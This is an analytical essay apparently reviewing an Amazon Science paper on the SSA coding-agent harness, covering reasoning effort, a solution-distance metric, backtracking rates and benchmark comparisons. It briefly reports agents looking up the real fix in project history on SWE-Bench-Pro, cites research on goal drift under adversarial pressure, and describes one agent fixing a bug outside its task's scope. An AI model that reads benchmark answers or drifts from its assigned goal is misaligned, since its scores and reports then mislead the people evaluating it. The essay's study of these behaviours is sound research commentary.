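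This is evidence that an interface can change how much a model reasons, but not that the extra reasoning gave Claude false beliefs, since the drawback the paper describes is the time it takes. The paper lists batching among several factors that can each change Terminal-Bench-2 scores by 5 to 10 points, but doesn't give each model family's scores with and without batching. The list of tools is also slightly puzzling because it assigns batch tools to Gemini and the GPT models on Terminal-Bench-2 but the single-command version to Grok, even though batching reportedly helped Grok.

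### Most models ran at high effort

Amazon's results can't show that less reasoning would be better, because most of the models with an effort setting ran at or near the highest one. The scientists followed each model's documentation where it recommended settings for high reasoning. The GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 models ran at "xhigh," and Gemini at "high." On Deep-SWE, all the Claude models, the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, Kimi-K3 and Muse Spark 1.3 ran at "max."

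Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on Terminal-Bench-2 with its thinking mode off, and Amazon Science reports that Opus 4.5 ran without thinking on both SWE-Bench benchmarks. But each model ran in only one configuration per benchmark, so no model ran at two effort levels on the same tasks.

The researchers may already have the data for a better test. SSA records the number of reasoning tokens in each cycle, and a language model labelled every tool call by its purpose, such as reading code or running tests. For tasks that a model solved in some of its five runs and failed in others, the researchers could compare how long it reasoned between checks in the successful and failed runs. This would show whether longer reasoning between checks is associated with failure, which the paper doesn't report. It wouldn't prove that long reasoning caused the failures, since a model might reason longer when it is already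 stuck.

### An earlier study of overthinking

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), the closest independent test, appeared more than a year before Amazon's paper. It defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback from the environment. This definition doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, and it describes nearly the same failure as Amazon's paper.

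They ran 19 models on SWE-Bench-Verified and analyzed 3,908 trajectories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each trajectory an overthinking score from 0 to 10, based on whether the agent kept planning without making progress, sent several dependent actions without waiting for results, or ended a task based on a predicted outcome instead of testing it. The scoring model wasn't given information about whether the repair had passed. As a check, four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

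Higher overthinking scores were associated with fewer solved tasks. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each extra point corresponded to a drop in the share of tasks solved of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and about 16 for other models. But these regressions appear to compare whole models with each other. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores and would probably have solved fewer tasks anyway, so the drop can't all be an effect of overthinking.

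A comparison within one model is more informative. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks at low reasoning effort. When the researchers generated two attempts per task and kept the one with the lower overthinking score, the result rose to 27.3%, and with three attempts it rose to 30.3%. The score therefore helped to pick out successful attempts. But an agent that gives up without testing anything gets a high score and will usually fail, so the score may partly reflect failure instead of measuring its cause.

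Cuadron and colleagues' results on the amount of reasoning contradict Fortune's version. o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks at high effort and 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort, at 2.43 compared with 2.77. They describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by only about 14%. They conclude that more reasoning tokens may reduce overthinking in agents.

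Changing the interface to native function calling, in which a model sends its tool calls in a structured format that it supports directly, made a much larger difference. It raised o1's result at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, the gain was only from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubt that function calling alone explains the improvement. Still, the result supports Amazon's argument about the harness better than it supports a warning about long reasoning, because some of what looks like overthinking may come from a model having trouble using its tools.

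### Newer tests of reasoning effort

The models in that study are now old, but tests from 2026 also showed that more reasoning often helps, up to a point. In the four-level test by Zeng and colleagues, Kimi-K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. Going from high to max used another 0.80 million tokens and brought no measurable gain. On tasks the model solved at both settings, max cost 1.62 times as much as high.

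Kimi-K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per run at max effort as at low effort. The extra reasoning didn't raise the score, but the judging model rated 66% of the reasoning at max as useful. On most benchmarks, the wasted share was highest early in a run and lower toward the end. Higher effort generally brought more repetition within the reasoning but fewer explorations that turned out to be unnecessary. Wasted reasoning is a different problem from false assumptions, but these results give no sign that reasoning steadily drifts off task as it gets longer.

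*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a perfect program on the first try in 5 of 18 attempts at high effort and 16 of 18 at the next level up. Access to Playwright, a tool that lets an agent operate a web browser, hadn't brought the same reliability. The study is small and observational, and the average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42 because most programs were already nearly perfect. Extra effort made no difference when the design prompt was abridged.

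In the study's simplest condition, the two effort levels produced about the same number of output tokens, so an effort setting isn't a direct measure of how much a model writes. It can also change how often the model acts. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 took 9 turns to build the core of a business-management system at low effort and 18 at medium. Its score was the same at all five effort levels on this task and a second one, but it already had full marks at the default setting, so the test could show that higher effort used more resources but not that it improved the result.

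More reasoning doesn't fix every kind of error. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether agents leave code alone when a reported bug doesn't exist. This is close to Amazon's concern, because an agent that checks the code carefully should find nothing to repair. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. These differences are well within the margin of error of about 7 points either way. The figures didn't fall, as they should have if longer reasoning made the model more likely to accept the false report.

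Changing the prompt had a bigger effect than changing the effort. The researchers suggest that agents need to be told that making no change is acceptable. This gives some support to Amazon's use of prompts to steer behaviour, although this instruction is more specific than a target number of tool calls.

These studies count against a general rule that longer reasoning leads to worse results. They are a weaker test of what Gupta and colleagues wrote, because effort settings affect the total amount of reasoning, not how it is spread over a run. With the same number of tokens, an agent could think briefly a hundred times and look at a result after each step, or think once for a very long time and then act. Amazon's scientists are worried about the second pattern, and some of the Claude models they tested could reason between tool calls, which makes the first pattern possible at high effort.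 A proper test would keep total reasoning roughly constant and change how often the agent checks.

### False beliefs and goal drift

In the currency example, the agent was trying to fix the emails the whole time, but it was wrong about how the shop's software worked. The phrase "straying off task" in Fortune's headline suggests a different problem, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing its task. That could happen even if the agent understood the software perfectly, for example if it redesigned the email templates and left the wrong currency in place.

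*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this second problem goal drift and defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. The researchers exposed agents to competing goals in their environment, or had them first pursue another goal as a means to an end, and measured drift by comparing the agents' behaviour with a neutral baseline.

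All the evaluated agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and put them under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Further experiments suggested that the agents drifted partly because they became more likely to continue patterns in the context as it grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows up on this work and is also about pressure from the context.

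Arike and colleagues attribute drift to what builds up in an agent's context, while the Amazon scientists' passage on reasoning is about what an agent fails to look up. The remedies also differ. Reading the `get_currency` function would correct a false belief about it, but wouldn't return an agent to its task if it had moved on to redesigning templates. More tool calls might even make drift worse, because each result lengthens the context, but neither group tested how a reasoning nudge affects an agent's goals.

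One of Amazon's prompts, written for Qwen3.6 on Terminal-Bench-2, addresses both problems. It adds a final step to stop the model from finishing too early. The model has to reread the task, list every requirement it can check, and run a command to test each one against the actual result. Rereading the task could bring a drifting agent back to its goal, and the commands could expose a false belief about what it has built.

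## Measuring when an agent moves toward or away from a solution

A benchmark score can't show whether an agent moved away from a solution during a run. GPT-5.4 repaired the Astropy bug in a single edit. In another run on the same bug, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the same repair, undid it, fixed something else and then put the repair back. Both runs passed the tests, so they count equally toward pass@1. Among failed runs, an agent that writes a correct fix and then replaces it gets the same zero as one that never opens the right file.

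Gupta and colleagues used the recorded runs to estimate how much of a correct fix the agent's files contained after each edit. This estimate depends only on the files, not on the model's reasoning, so a false belief affects it only if the belief leads the model to change the code.

### How solution distance works

The calculation starts with a collection of fixes that pass a task's tests. Each fix becomes a set of changed lines, each recorded with its file, its text and whether the fix adds or removes it. Replacing one line counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Blank lines and indentation don't count. The researchers build the same kind of set for the agent's files by comparing them with the original project.

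For each known fix, they work out what share of its changes the agent has already made. The solution distance is one minus the largest of these shares:

D(t) = 1 − max over known fixes P of (changes in P that the agent has made) / (all changes in P)

Here t is the position in the run, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The distance is 1 before the agent has edited anything and 0 once its files contain every change in at least one known fix. An agent that has made three of the four changes in one known fix and two of the six in another has a distance of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

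Extra changes don't affect the distance. If an agent makes all eight changes in a fix and also adds two comments, its distance is 0. The Jaccard distance, a more symmetrical measure, is 1 minus the number of changes two patches share divided by the total number of distinct changes in both. Here it would be 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. Gupta and colleagues decided against it because agents often add harmless lines. But harmful lines don't count either, so an agent can reach a distance of 0 with code that still fails the tests.

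### Where the known fixes come from

In the main part of the study, 21 models tried every SWE-Bench task five times, for a total of 105 attempts per task. Every attempt that passed the tests supplied one known fix. When no attempt passed, the researchers used the gold patch, the correct fix that comes with the benchmark.

| | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
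| Tasks that at least one run solved | 474 | 562 |
| Average number of solved runs on those tasks | about 82 | about 60 |
| Tasks with only the gold patch | 26 | 169 |

The researchers merged nearly identical fixes, but most fixes remained separate. A task with 60 known fixes has fewer than 60 distinct solutions, because two programmers can write the same repair with different variable names or put a check in a different place.

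Many patches also included files that belonged to neither the original project nor the gold patch, such as scripts that an agent had written to reproduce the bug. These files contained about 31% of the changed lines. Another agent could solve the task without writing those lines, so the researchers dropped any such file unless at least 30% of the runs had created it.

They also add each solved run's own final patch to the fixes they compare it with, so every solved run ends at a distance of 0. They first compared each run only with fixes from other runs, but some runs that had passed the tests then finished above 0 because no other run had written the repair in quite the same way. The correction is sensible, but it favors solved runs, because their progress toward their own patches always counts, while failed runs are still compared only with other runs' fixes.

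The method doesn't work for Terminal-Bench-2, which has no gold patches that list changes line by line. The distance results therefore cover only the two SWE-Bench benchmarks and Deep-SWE.

### Rebuilding the files after each edit

A trajectory contains the agent's requests to edit files, but not the full files after each edit. A shortcut that credited the agent with each line of its final patch when that line first appeared in a tool call would never show the distance rising, even if the agent later deleted the line.

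Gupta and colleagues instead wrote a program that starts with the original files, repeats the agent's edits in order and recalculates the distance after each one. It reads the different edit formats that SSA gives to different models and tolerates the same differences in spacing as SSA's editor. It also repeats the steps an agent takes to undo its work, including the editor's undo command and commands in git, the program that tracks changes to a project.

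The program doesn't run the agent's scripts, so it misses changes that an agent makes to a file with a Python script or with `sed`, a command for editing text. When a solved run's final patch contains lines that the program missed, it assigns them to the last edit it detected in that file, or to the last command that mentioned the file. The progress measured at the end of such a run is correct, but the timing of that progress is partly a guess.

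The measured distance can depend on how changed lines are listed. In an internal test, a simpler listing method raised the distance at the end of runs by about 0.2 because it missed lines that the agent had removed or changed whenever the same text also appeared elsewhere in the file.

### Best-so-far distance and backtracking

Two more quantities describe whether an agent has lost ground. M(t) is the smallest distance the run has reached so far, and B(t) is how far the agent now stands above it:

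M(t) = the minimum of D from the start of the run to t

B(t) = D(t) − M(t)

Suppose an agent gets within 0.2 of a solution, then removes some of its work and ends up 0.6 away. Its best-so-far distance, M, is 0.2, and its backtracking depth is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The depth can't be negative, because M is the minimum of all the distances so far, including the current one.

Gupta and colleagues also count backtracking edits, which increase the distance to a solution. This is not quite the same as measuring how far the agent is from its best position so far. If an agent that had earlier reached a distance of 0.2 makes an edit that moves it from 0.6 to 0.4, that edit is progress, but the agent is still 0.2 above its best.

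The averages over many runs split in the same way:

average D(t) = average M(t) + average B(t)

This follows from the definition of B, which can be rearranged as D(t) = M(t) + B(t) for every run. Averaging both sides over all N runs gives the equation for the averages. Since B is never negative, values from different runs can't cancel out. The average of B is therefore 0 at a given moment only if no run is above its own best value so far, and it stays at 0 throughout only if no run ever moves away from a solution.

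The theorem in the paper adds a second way to calculate the average of M. Take a run whose best distance so far is 0.3. It has not yet reached any level from 0 up to 0.3, and those levels take up 0.3 of the scale. Its M is therefore the length of the part of the scale it hasn't reached. For a group of runs, the average M is the area under a curve that gives, for each level θ between 0 and 1, the share of runs that have not yet reached θ:

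average M(t) = ∫₀¹ S_θ(t) dθ

This is useful because an average distance can be misleading. If four agents each write a complete fix in one edit, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average distance falls in steps from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, as if they had all worked gradually, although none ever had half a fix. But at every moment the share S_θ is the same for every level below 1, so each agent must have passed all the levels at once.

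### Three runs in detail

The task django-11292 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Claude Opus 4.6 solved it with a fix that changes eight lines in three places. Its first edit made two of the eight changes, and later edits brought the total to four and then eight. Measured against that fix alone, its distance from the solution falls from 1 to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.

The actual distance after the first edit is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, not 1 − 2/8. This is because another known fix, used in 22 of the 104 solved runs, has only six changes, and the agent had already made two of them. After the second edit, the eight-line fix is the closest. All three edits came between 27% and 29% of the way through the run. The agent later made three more small refinements but kept all eight changes.

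On django-14140, Gemini 3 Flash found the solution much earlier but then lost it. Its first edit, 15% of the way through the run, contained exactly the twelve changes in the gold patch, so the distance fell to 0. At 46%, it replaced this code with a seven-line check that contained only one of the twelve changes, and the distance rose to 11/12, or 0.92. Three more edits shortened the check but didn't restore the first version. The run failed with a distance of about 0.9.

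In the third run, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the Astropy bug, astropy-12907. The agent made the correct one-line repair 13% of the way through and could have stopped there. Instead, it tried a more complicated example and thought the output looked wrong. At 27% it used git to restore the original file and compare the results with and without its repair. This led it to a separate bug in the same file, where a call to the function `np.roll` lacked a setting and scrambled a table. It fixed that bug at 61% and later put the first repair back, and the run passed.

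| Run | Event | D | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11292 | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | First edit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| | Second edit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | Third edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| django-14140 | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Correct fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fix replaced | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| | End | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| astropy-12907 | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Correct fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fix undone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
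| | Other bug fixed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| | Correct fix restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value in the Astropy run is 0.50, even though fixing an unrelated bug brings the agent no closer to the gold patch, because the agent's own final patch also counts as a known fix. That patch contains both repairs, a total of four changes, and the agent had made two of the four at this point.

These runs also show how the averages split. The following table gives their distances at three points, along with the averages:

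| | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D for django-11292 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D for django-14140 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| D for astropy-12907 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average D | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Average M | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Average B | 0 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Halfway through, all three agents had already written a complete fix, but two had since moved away from a solution. Those two account for all of the average distance, which is almost twice as high as it was at t = 0.2. From the average alone, the agents would still seem far from finding a solution.

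### Which of these agents strayed from the task

Opus 4.6 plainly didn't. Gemini 3 Flash moved away from the correct answer but was still working on the same function and problem when it stopped.

The bug appears to be the one described in *Remove special kwarg deconstruct case for Q objects with 1 child* (2021), an entry in Django's public bug tracker. A `Q` object holds conditions for a database search, and its `deconstruct` function breaks it into parts. The old code treated objects with a single condition differently. It assumed the condition was a name and a value, and it crashed when the condition was something else, as Django's example shows.

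The ticket proposes removing the special case. It also mentions a "more backward-compatible approach," which keeps the special case but first checks that the condition really is a pair. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have started with the simple solution and then moved to something like this check. Django's own test for the function now passes only if a single condition comes back in the new form, so a repair that preserves the old form would fail. If the benchmark uses the same test, the agent failed because it chose the more cautious of two designs. It gave up a passing answer, but this was a mistake about how to do the task.

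Gemini 3.1 Pro's run on the Astropy bug is harder to classify. The model undid its repair as an experiment, and the prompt included instructions to think about edge cases. But it also limited the model to the minimal changes needed to resolve the reported issue, so the additional repair of the `np.roll` bug, which was not part of that issue, was strictly outside the task. Some maintainers would be glad to have the extra repair, while others would want it in a separate patch.

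The backtracking measure doesn't capture this distinction. It registers the removal of the correct repair, which was a reasonable test, but not the decision to fix a second bug. It also depends on which command the agent uses. Agents sometimes set their changes aside with `git stash`, test the original code and restore the changes with `git stash pop`. Gupta and colleagues don't count this as backtracking because the changes are removed only briefly. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed its changes for much the same purpose, but it used `git checkout`, which discards them, so its run reached the greatest possible depth.

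An agent could leave its task entirely without any backtracking. In the online shop example, an agent that redesigns the email templates and never corrects the wrong currency would stay at a distance of 1 throughout. Its curve would look the same as that of an agent still searching for the bug, so detecting this kind of goal drift would require reading the trajectory.

### How often models backtrack

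The three models in the first rows of this table solve almost the same share of SWE-Bench-Verified, but they differ widely in how many of their edits increase the distance:

| Model | Solved on SWE-Bench-Verified | Backtracking edits on SWE-Bench-Verified | Backtracking edits on SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
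| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 77.6% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 51.4% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

Gupta and colleagues list 24 models with backtracking rates from 0.9% to 16.9% on SWE-Bench-Verified. Claude Opus 5.0 scored highest, solving 96.6% of the tasks with a backtracking rate of 9.0%, while the small gpt-oss-20b solved 59.8% with a rate of 1.2%. The correlation between score and backtracking rate is about 0.4, so higher-scoring models tended to backtrack somewhat more often. With 24 models from a few companies, this is weak evidence of a connection, but it gives no reason to treat backtracking as a sign of a poor agent.

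All these rates come from solved runs only, so the agent eventually recovered from every reversal in the tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14.2% includes its successful run on the Astropy bug, for example, but Gemini 3 Flash's 16.9% leaves out its failure on django-14140. The rates therefore don't measure how often backtracking makes an agent fail, which is probably what a company would most want to know before letting an agent work on its code.

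In the paper's plot, the average distance of failed runs levels off above 0, but that average combines agents that never came close to a fix with agents that had one and lost it. The best-so-far distance, M, could separate them, because a failed run with a final M of 0 must at some point have contained every change in a known fix. The number of such runs would show how common failures like django-14140 are, but the tables don't include it.

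As a check, the researchers also counted the tool calls in which an agent explicitly undid something with the editor's undo command or git. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 0.14 undo calls for each call that edited code or tests, Opus 4.6 made 0.087, Sonnet 4.6 made 0.061, and the GPT models made almost none. The first three figures are close to those models' backtracking rates of 14.2%, 9.4% and 5.4%. The two methods aren't fully independent because both look for the same undo commands. Still, the match suggests that much of the backtracking in solved runs is deliberate, as it was on the Astropy bug, and that agents less often damage a good fix by gradually rewriting it.

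### Why the rates fall on larger tasks

Backtracking is much rarer on the harder benchmarks, with rates of 0.3% to 5.9% on SWE-Bench-Pro and 0.2% to 2.0% on Deep-SWE. Claude Opus 5.0, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.0 ran on both SWE-Bench-Verified and Deep-SWE, and their rates were 9.0% to 9.9% on the first and 1.2% to 1.7% on the second. So the drop isn't explained by most of the models on Deep-SWE being newer.

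The size of the repairs is a more likely reason. Many fixes in SWE-Bench-Verified are only a few lines long, so one undo command can remove the entire fix and send the distance from 0 back to 1. Reversals of that size are common there and almost absent on SWE-Bench-Pro, where a fix spans several files and agents usually edit one file at a time. The rate is also a share of all edits, so an agent that undoes one edit has a rate of 20% if it made five edits and 2% if it made fifty. The lower rates therefore don't mean that agents are less likely to reverse course on large tasks.

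Backtracking rates are consistent across the two SWE-Bench benchmarks for only some models, although Gupta and colleagues list backtracking patterns among the behavioral signatures that stay stable across benchmarks. GPT-5.2-codex has the lowest rate on both, and Grok 4.2 is high on both. But Opus 4.6 backtracked seven times as often as GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench-Verified and slightly less often than it on SWE-Bench-Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was far above Grok's on Verified and far below it on Pro. A company that picks a model because it rarely backtracks on small repairs could easily find that other models backtrack less on large ones.

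Some of the fall from 9.4% to 0.4% may come from the test conditions. The SWE-Bench-Pro runs used the public containers, where a few models, including Opus 4.6, sometimes looked up the real fix in the project's later history. An agent that has seen the answer has less reason to try something and undo it. These lookups affected only a small share of tasks, so they can't account for the whole fall.

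Editing tools may also explain some of the differences between families. GPT models edit with `apply_patch`, which can change several places at once, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen models mostly replace one passage at a time. A model that plans a whole patch before sending it has fewer chances to reverse its edits in the files, even if it changed its mind while reasoning. No model ran with both kinds of editor, so how much of the GPT models' low rate is due to the models themselves cannot be determined.

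### How early the fix arrives

The same data provide two measures of timing, again for solved runs. The first is the point in the run at which the distance falls to 0.1 or less. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Opus 5.0 reaches this point earliest, at 37% of the run, and Grok 4.2 reaches it latest, at 95%. The second is the average distance over the whole run, which is 0.25 for Opus 5.0 and 0.68 for GPT-5.2-codex.

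Arrival time is measured as a fraction of each run's length, so a late arrival doesn't necessarily mean slow work. A model that reads carefully, makes one correct edit and stops will arrive late. If it spent a long time on tests after that edit, it would arrive early. Opus 5.0 evidently does most of its work after the fix is nearly complete.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why both measures are useful. Gemini is closer to a solution on average over a run, with a distance of 0.43 compared with 0.58 for Opus, but it reaches a distance of 0.1 later, at 89% of the run compared with 79%. Gemini would show this pattern if it often wrote a large part of the fix early and then removed or revised it.

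### When models edit and when they test

Solution distance doesn't measure what an agent does between edits. To study this, Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label every tool call in the trajectories. The model was given each call and the calls around it, and chose labels from fixed lists. It recorded, for example, whether a call changed the project's code, ran the project's own tests or ran a temporary script the agent had written. It also assigned each call to a phase: exploring the project, locating the fault, implementing the fix or verifying it.

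On SWE-Bench-Verified, Opus 4.6 began running temporary test scripts almost immediately. Its edits peaked around the middle of the run, and it ran the project's own tests heavily toward the end. GPT-5.4 gradually increased its use of temporary scripts and ran the project's tests less. The GPT-5 models generally spent little time exploring before they started implementing and verifying, while Gemini and the Qwen3-Coder models divided their time more evenly among the phases. Gemini also used a larger share of its calls to edit code, which fits its higher rate of backtracking.

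Opus 4.6 tested more than GPT-5.4 but solved nearly the same share of tasks, so the extra testing gave it no visible advantage. Opus may still have needed those tests to do as well as it did. Because these are two different models, only a comparison of Opus runs with more and less testing could settle the question.

The prompts make it harder to attribute these habits to the models. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Opus 4.6 was told to use its tools ideally more than 100 times, while GPT-5.4 could make as many calls as it liked. An agent with a target of 100 calls has an obvious reason to run more tests. On SWE-Bench-Pro, where Opus had no such target, it used fewer temporary scripts. But GPT-5.4 also tested less there, and its instructions about tool use hadn't changed, so the prompt can't be the only cause. Both models used a larger share of their calls for editing on SWE-Bench-Pro, probably because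 the repairs are longer, and this by itself leaves a smaller share for everything else.

Some differences between models come from how the judge labels their actions. GPT and Gemini models write and run a temporary script in a single command, which the judge labels only as running a script, so they appear to write hardly any. Claude and Qwen3-Coder models save the script first and run it in a separate call, so the judge labels both the writing and the running.

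The judge, Opus 4.6, also labelled runs in which Opus 4.6 was the agent. This matters less than it would if the judge were rating quality, because most of the labels record plain facts, such as whether a command ran the tests. The phase labels require more interpretation, since an agent that runs a script might be reproducing the bug or verifying the fix, depending on what it has already changed. The judge could rate its confidence as high, medium or low, but Gupta and colleagues describe no comparison with human labels.

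### Text, meaning and missing solutions

Solution distance compares text, but two pieces of code can do the same thing without sharing a line. If an agent takes an approach that no other run has tried and fails the tests because of one small mistake, its distance can stay near 1 to the end, even though a programmer might need only a minute to fix it. If the agent had passed, its patch would have counted as a known fix and its distance would have ended at 0. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a future version could compare the structure of the code or have a language model estimate how much of the fix is complete.

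Comparing text can also make a sensible change of plan look like a setback. Suppose an agent has made four of the eight changes in one known fix, so its distance is 0.5. It notices that another approach is cleaner, deletes its work and makes two of the ten changes the other approach needs. The distance rises to 0.8 and the edit counts as backtracking, even if the agent later finishes the second approach.

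These problems are worse for harder tasks. An easy task may have more than 80 known fixes, so a new solution will probably resemble one of them. For 169 tasks in SWE-Bench-Pro, the gold patch is the only known fix, so any agent that takes a different route will seem far from a solution. This hardly affects the backtracking rates in the tables, because they cover solved runs and none of the 21 models in the main study solved those tasks. The curves for failed runs matter most for understanding failure, but this problem makes them the least reliable part of the analysis.

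### No link to long reasoning

None of these measurements tests the claim that agents go wrong when they reason for too long without checking. The distance measure doesn't include the amount of reasoning, and the published tables don't relate backtracking to the amount of reasoning either. Gupta and colleagues describe what Gemini 3 Flash changed on django-14140, but not what it was thinking between the correct fix and the edit that replaced it. Nearly a third of the run lies between those two edits, and the agent may have reasoned its way to rejecting the fix, or it may have run a test and misread the result.

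The distance data also don't test Amazon Science's explanation that clutter in the context window causes drift. They record that the files moved away from a solution, but not whether the model intended the edit or the harness misapplied it.

SSA records reasoning-token counts, so the researchers could compare how much a model reasoned before its backtracking edits and before its other edits in the same run. They would also have to separate reversals that ruined a fix from those that tested one. On the Astropy bug, Gemini 3.1 Pro backtracked to check its work, the habit the researchers wanted their reasoning nudge to encourage.

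## Whether the harness explains the benchmark results

The paper's main evidence that the harness matters is benchmark scores, though two agents can reach the same score in very different ways. Gupta and colleagues compared SSA's pass@1 with figures published by others, usually in the model developer's own documentation. Of the 66 pairings of a model with a benchmark for which they found a published figure, SSA matched the figure in 44, exceeded it in 17 and fell short in 5.

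A match doesn't mean an equal score. It means that the published figure lies inside the 95% confidence interval around SSA's score, a range that allows for chance variation. The results differ by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Exceeded | Matched | Fell short | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 2 | 17 | 1 | −0.1 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | +1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | +2.9 |
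| Deep-SWE | 5 | 12 | 0 | +2.0 |

A positive average means SSA scored higher than the published figures. On SWE-Bench-Verified there was practically no difference. SSA scored below the published figure for 12 of the 20 models, above it for seven and level with it for one. The average on SWE-Bench-Pro falls to zero without one model, Qwen3-Coder Next.

### Scores for new and older models

The first four rows of this table show some of the newest models in the study, and the rest come from the original set of 21:

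| Model | Benchmark | SSA | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Deep-SWE | 74.33% ± 3.60 | 74.2% | Matched |
| GPT-6 Astra | Deep-SWE | 77.70% ± 3.43 | 74.1% | Exceeded |
| Kimi-K3 | Deep-SWE | 77.00% ± 3.47 | 67.5% | Exceeded |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | SWE-Bench-Verified | 96.60% ± 1.85 | 96.0% | Matched |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench-Verified | 80.80% ± 1.54 | 80.8% | Matched |
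| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench-2 | 72.58% ± 4.02 | 75.1% | Matched |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Terminal-Bench-2 | 63.59% ± 4.47 | 47.6% | Exceeded |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | SWE-Bench-Pro | 57.75% ± 1.60 | 44.3% | Exceeded |
| GPT-5.2-codex | SWE-Bench-Pro | 53.87% ± 1.61 | 56.4% | Fell short |

GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench-2 and GPT-5.2-codex on SWE-Bench-Pro both scored 2.5 points below OpenAI's figures. The first result counts as a match and the second as a shortfall because the benchmarks differ in size. Terminal-Bench-2 has only 89 tasks, so its intervals extend about 4 points either side of the score, compared with about 1.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro.

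Outsiders can use SSA's code to check a developer's claims, since it lets them get close to most of the official scores without access to the developer's own software. More evidence is needed to show that SSA gets these results by narrowing the intent-execution gap.

### How precise the matches are

Most of the paper's intervals fit the standard formula for independent trials. GPT-6 Astra made five runs on each of the 113 Deep-SWE tasks, a total of 565, which gives

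1.96 × √(0.777 × 0.223 / 565) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points either side. This treats the runs like 565 separate coin tosses. But a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so a second run on the same task adds less information than a run on a new one.

The pass@2 scores make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Astra's was 81.85%, so two runs on the same task both failed 18.15% of the time. If the runs were unrelated, both would fail only 0.223² = 5.0% of the time. The correlation between runs on the same task is therefore about

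(0.1815 − 0.0497) / (0.777 × 0.223) ≈ 0.76

With five runs per task, this makes the variance 1 + 4 × 0.76 ≈ 4 times as large as the simple formula gives. The interval therefore doubles to about 6.9 points on either side. That range includes OpenAI's figure of 74.1%, so Astra's result counts as matching that figure rather than exceeding it.

The wider interval is right for estimating how Astra would do on other tasks of this kind. It is too wide for judging whether SSA did better than OpenAI's set-up on these 113 tasks, because both were tested on the same easy and hard ones. Only the variation between repeated runs matters for that comparison, and it gives SSA's five-run average a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

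OpenAI's score presumably varies from run to run as well. If it varies as much as SSA's and came from a single run, only a difference of more than about 4.1 points would be distinguishable from chance. If it was an average of four runs, 2.5 points would be enough. The actual difference is 3.6 points, and the paper's tables don't give how many runs OpenAI's score is based on.

Wider intervals also make the main result look better. Correcting for repeated tasks widens the intervals, which leaves only three of SSA's five wins on Deep-SWE (Kimi-K3, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.5). It also removes four of the five shortfalls, so SSA would match or exceed the published score in 65 of 66 cases. A study with fewer tasks would have wider intervals and could easily have reached 66, so the average differences are more informative than the number of matches.

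### SSA against two open-source harnesses

Comparing SSA with other harnesses that anyone can run is a more direct test than comparing it with developers' figures. Amazon Science plots SSA against mini-SWE-agent, a popular open-source harness for programming tasks, on SWE-Bench-Verified. It also plots SSA against Terminus-2, the default agent in the benchmark-running program Harbor, on Terminal-Bench-2. It reports that SSA consistently did better.

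SSA's prompts and tools varied by model family, while each of the two rival harnesses used the same prompts, tool descriptions and output instructions for every model. Some of SSA's lead may come from this tailoring. The scientists could have tested this by running SSA with one fixed configuration or by tailoring mini-SWE-agent in the same way.

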